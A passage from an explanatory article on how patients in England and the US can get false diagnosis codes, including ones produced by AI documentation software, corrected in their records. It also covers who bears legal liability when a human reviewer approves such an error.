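Patients can't correct an entry they don't know exists. In England, many patients can read at least the recent part of their GP record in the NHS App, and anyone can ask their practice for a copy of their data, which it must normally provide free within a month. Checking the list of diagnoses after a hospital visit is worthwhile because few false codes trigger a letter the way the diabetes code did.

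Under the UK GDPR, patients can ask the practice to correct inaccurate data, and the practice normally has a month to respond. If it corrects the data, it must also tell the organisations it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A patient who doesn't get a satisfactory answer can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK GDPR.

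Practices often keep a doctor's mistaken diagnosis in the record, marked as wrong, because it explains the treatment that followed. That reason is weaker when software invented the diagnosis and no clinician made or acted on it. The practice should then remove the false code from the problem list and from anything it exports, but keep it in the restricted log for investigators.

Under HIPAA, American patients can ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. The hospital can amend the record by just adding a correction or a link to one, leaving the original text in place. A language model that later reads the record could extract a mistaken diagnosis again, so the correction needs to appear beside the error.

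### Liability when a reviewer approved the error

If a reviewer approves a false diabetes code and a drug prescribed because of it injures a patient, in England the patient would usually bring a negligence claim against the practice or hospital. The practice or hospital is generally liable for its employees' mistakes at work. The patient has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. If the reviewer was a receptionist, their approval doesn't automatically excuse the doctor who prescribed the drug without checking a blood test.

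The London patient would have had trouble bringing such a claim, because negligence law doesn't normally compensate people for brief worry. Data protection law can compensate for distress, but he would have had to show that the practice broke that law and that the breach caused his distress.

The practice might try to recover some of the cost from the supplier. The supplier would argue that its instructions tell users to check every code, and the practice would argue that the entire draft was false. The contract may settle how they share the cost, but under English law a supplier can't use it to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It is less certain whether a patient could sue the supplier under Britain's product liability law, because Parliament wrote that law in 1987 with physical goods in mind. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly includes software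 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

In the United States, negligence law varies by state. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that Joint Commission certification could serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation. Certification would be weak evidence about a particular false code, because it doesn't cover the tool that produced the code. Test results for that tool and for the people who reviewed its output would be far more relevant.

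A patient's lawyer could also use those results against the hospital, for example if they show that its reviewers miss three-quarters of wrong abbreviations and the hospital has changed nothing. A hospital that never tested its reviewers has no such results to disclose, although a court might hold the lack of testing against it. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, or other protection from liability, for hospitals that share information about AI safety events. This protection should cover the reporting but leave injured patients free to sue over the error. Otherwise, a hospital could escape liability for a known fault by reporting it.
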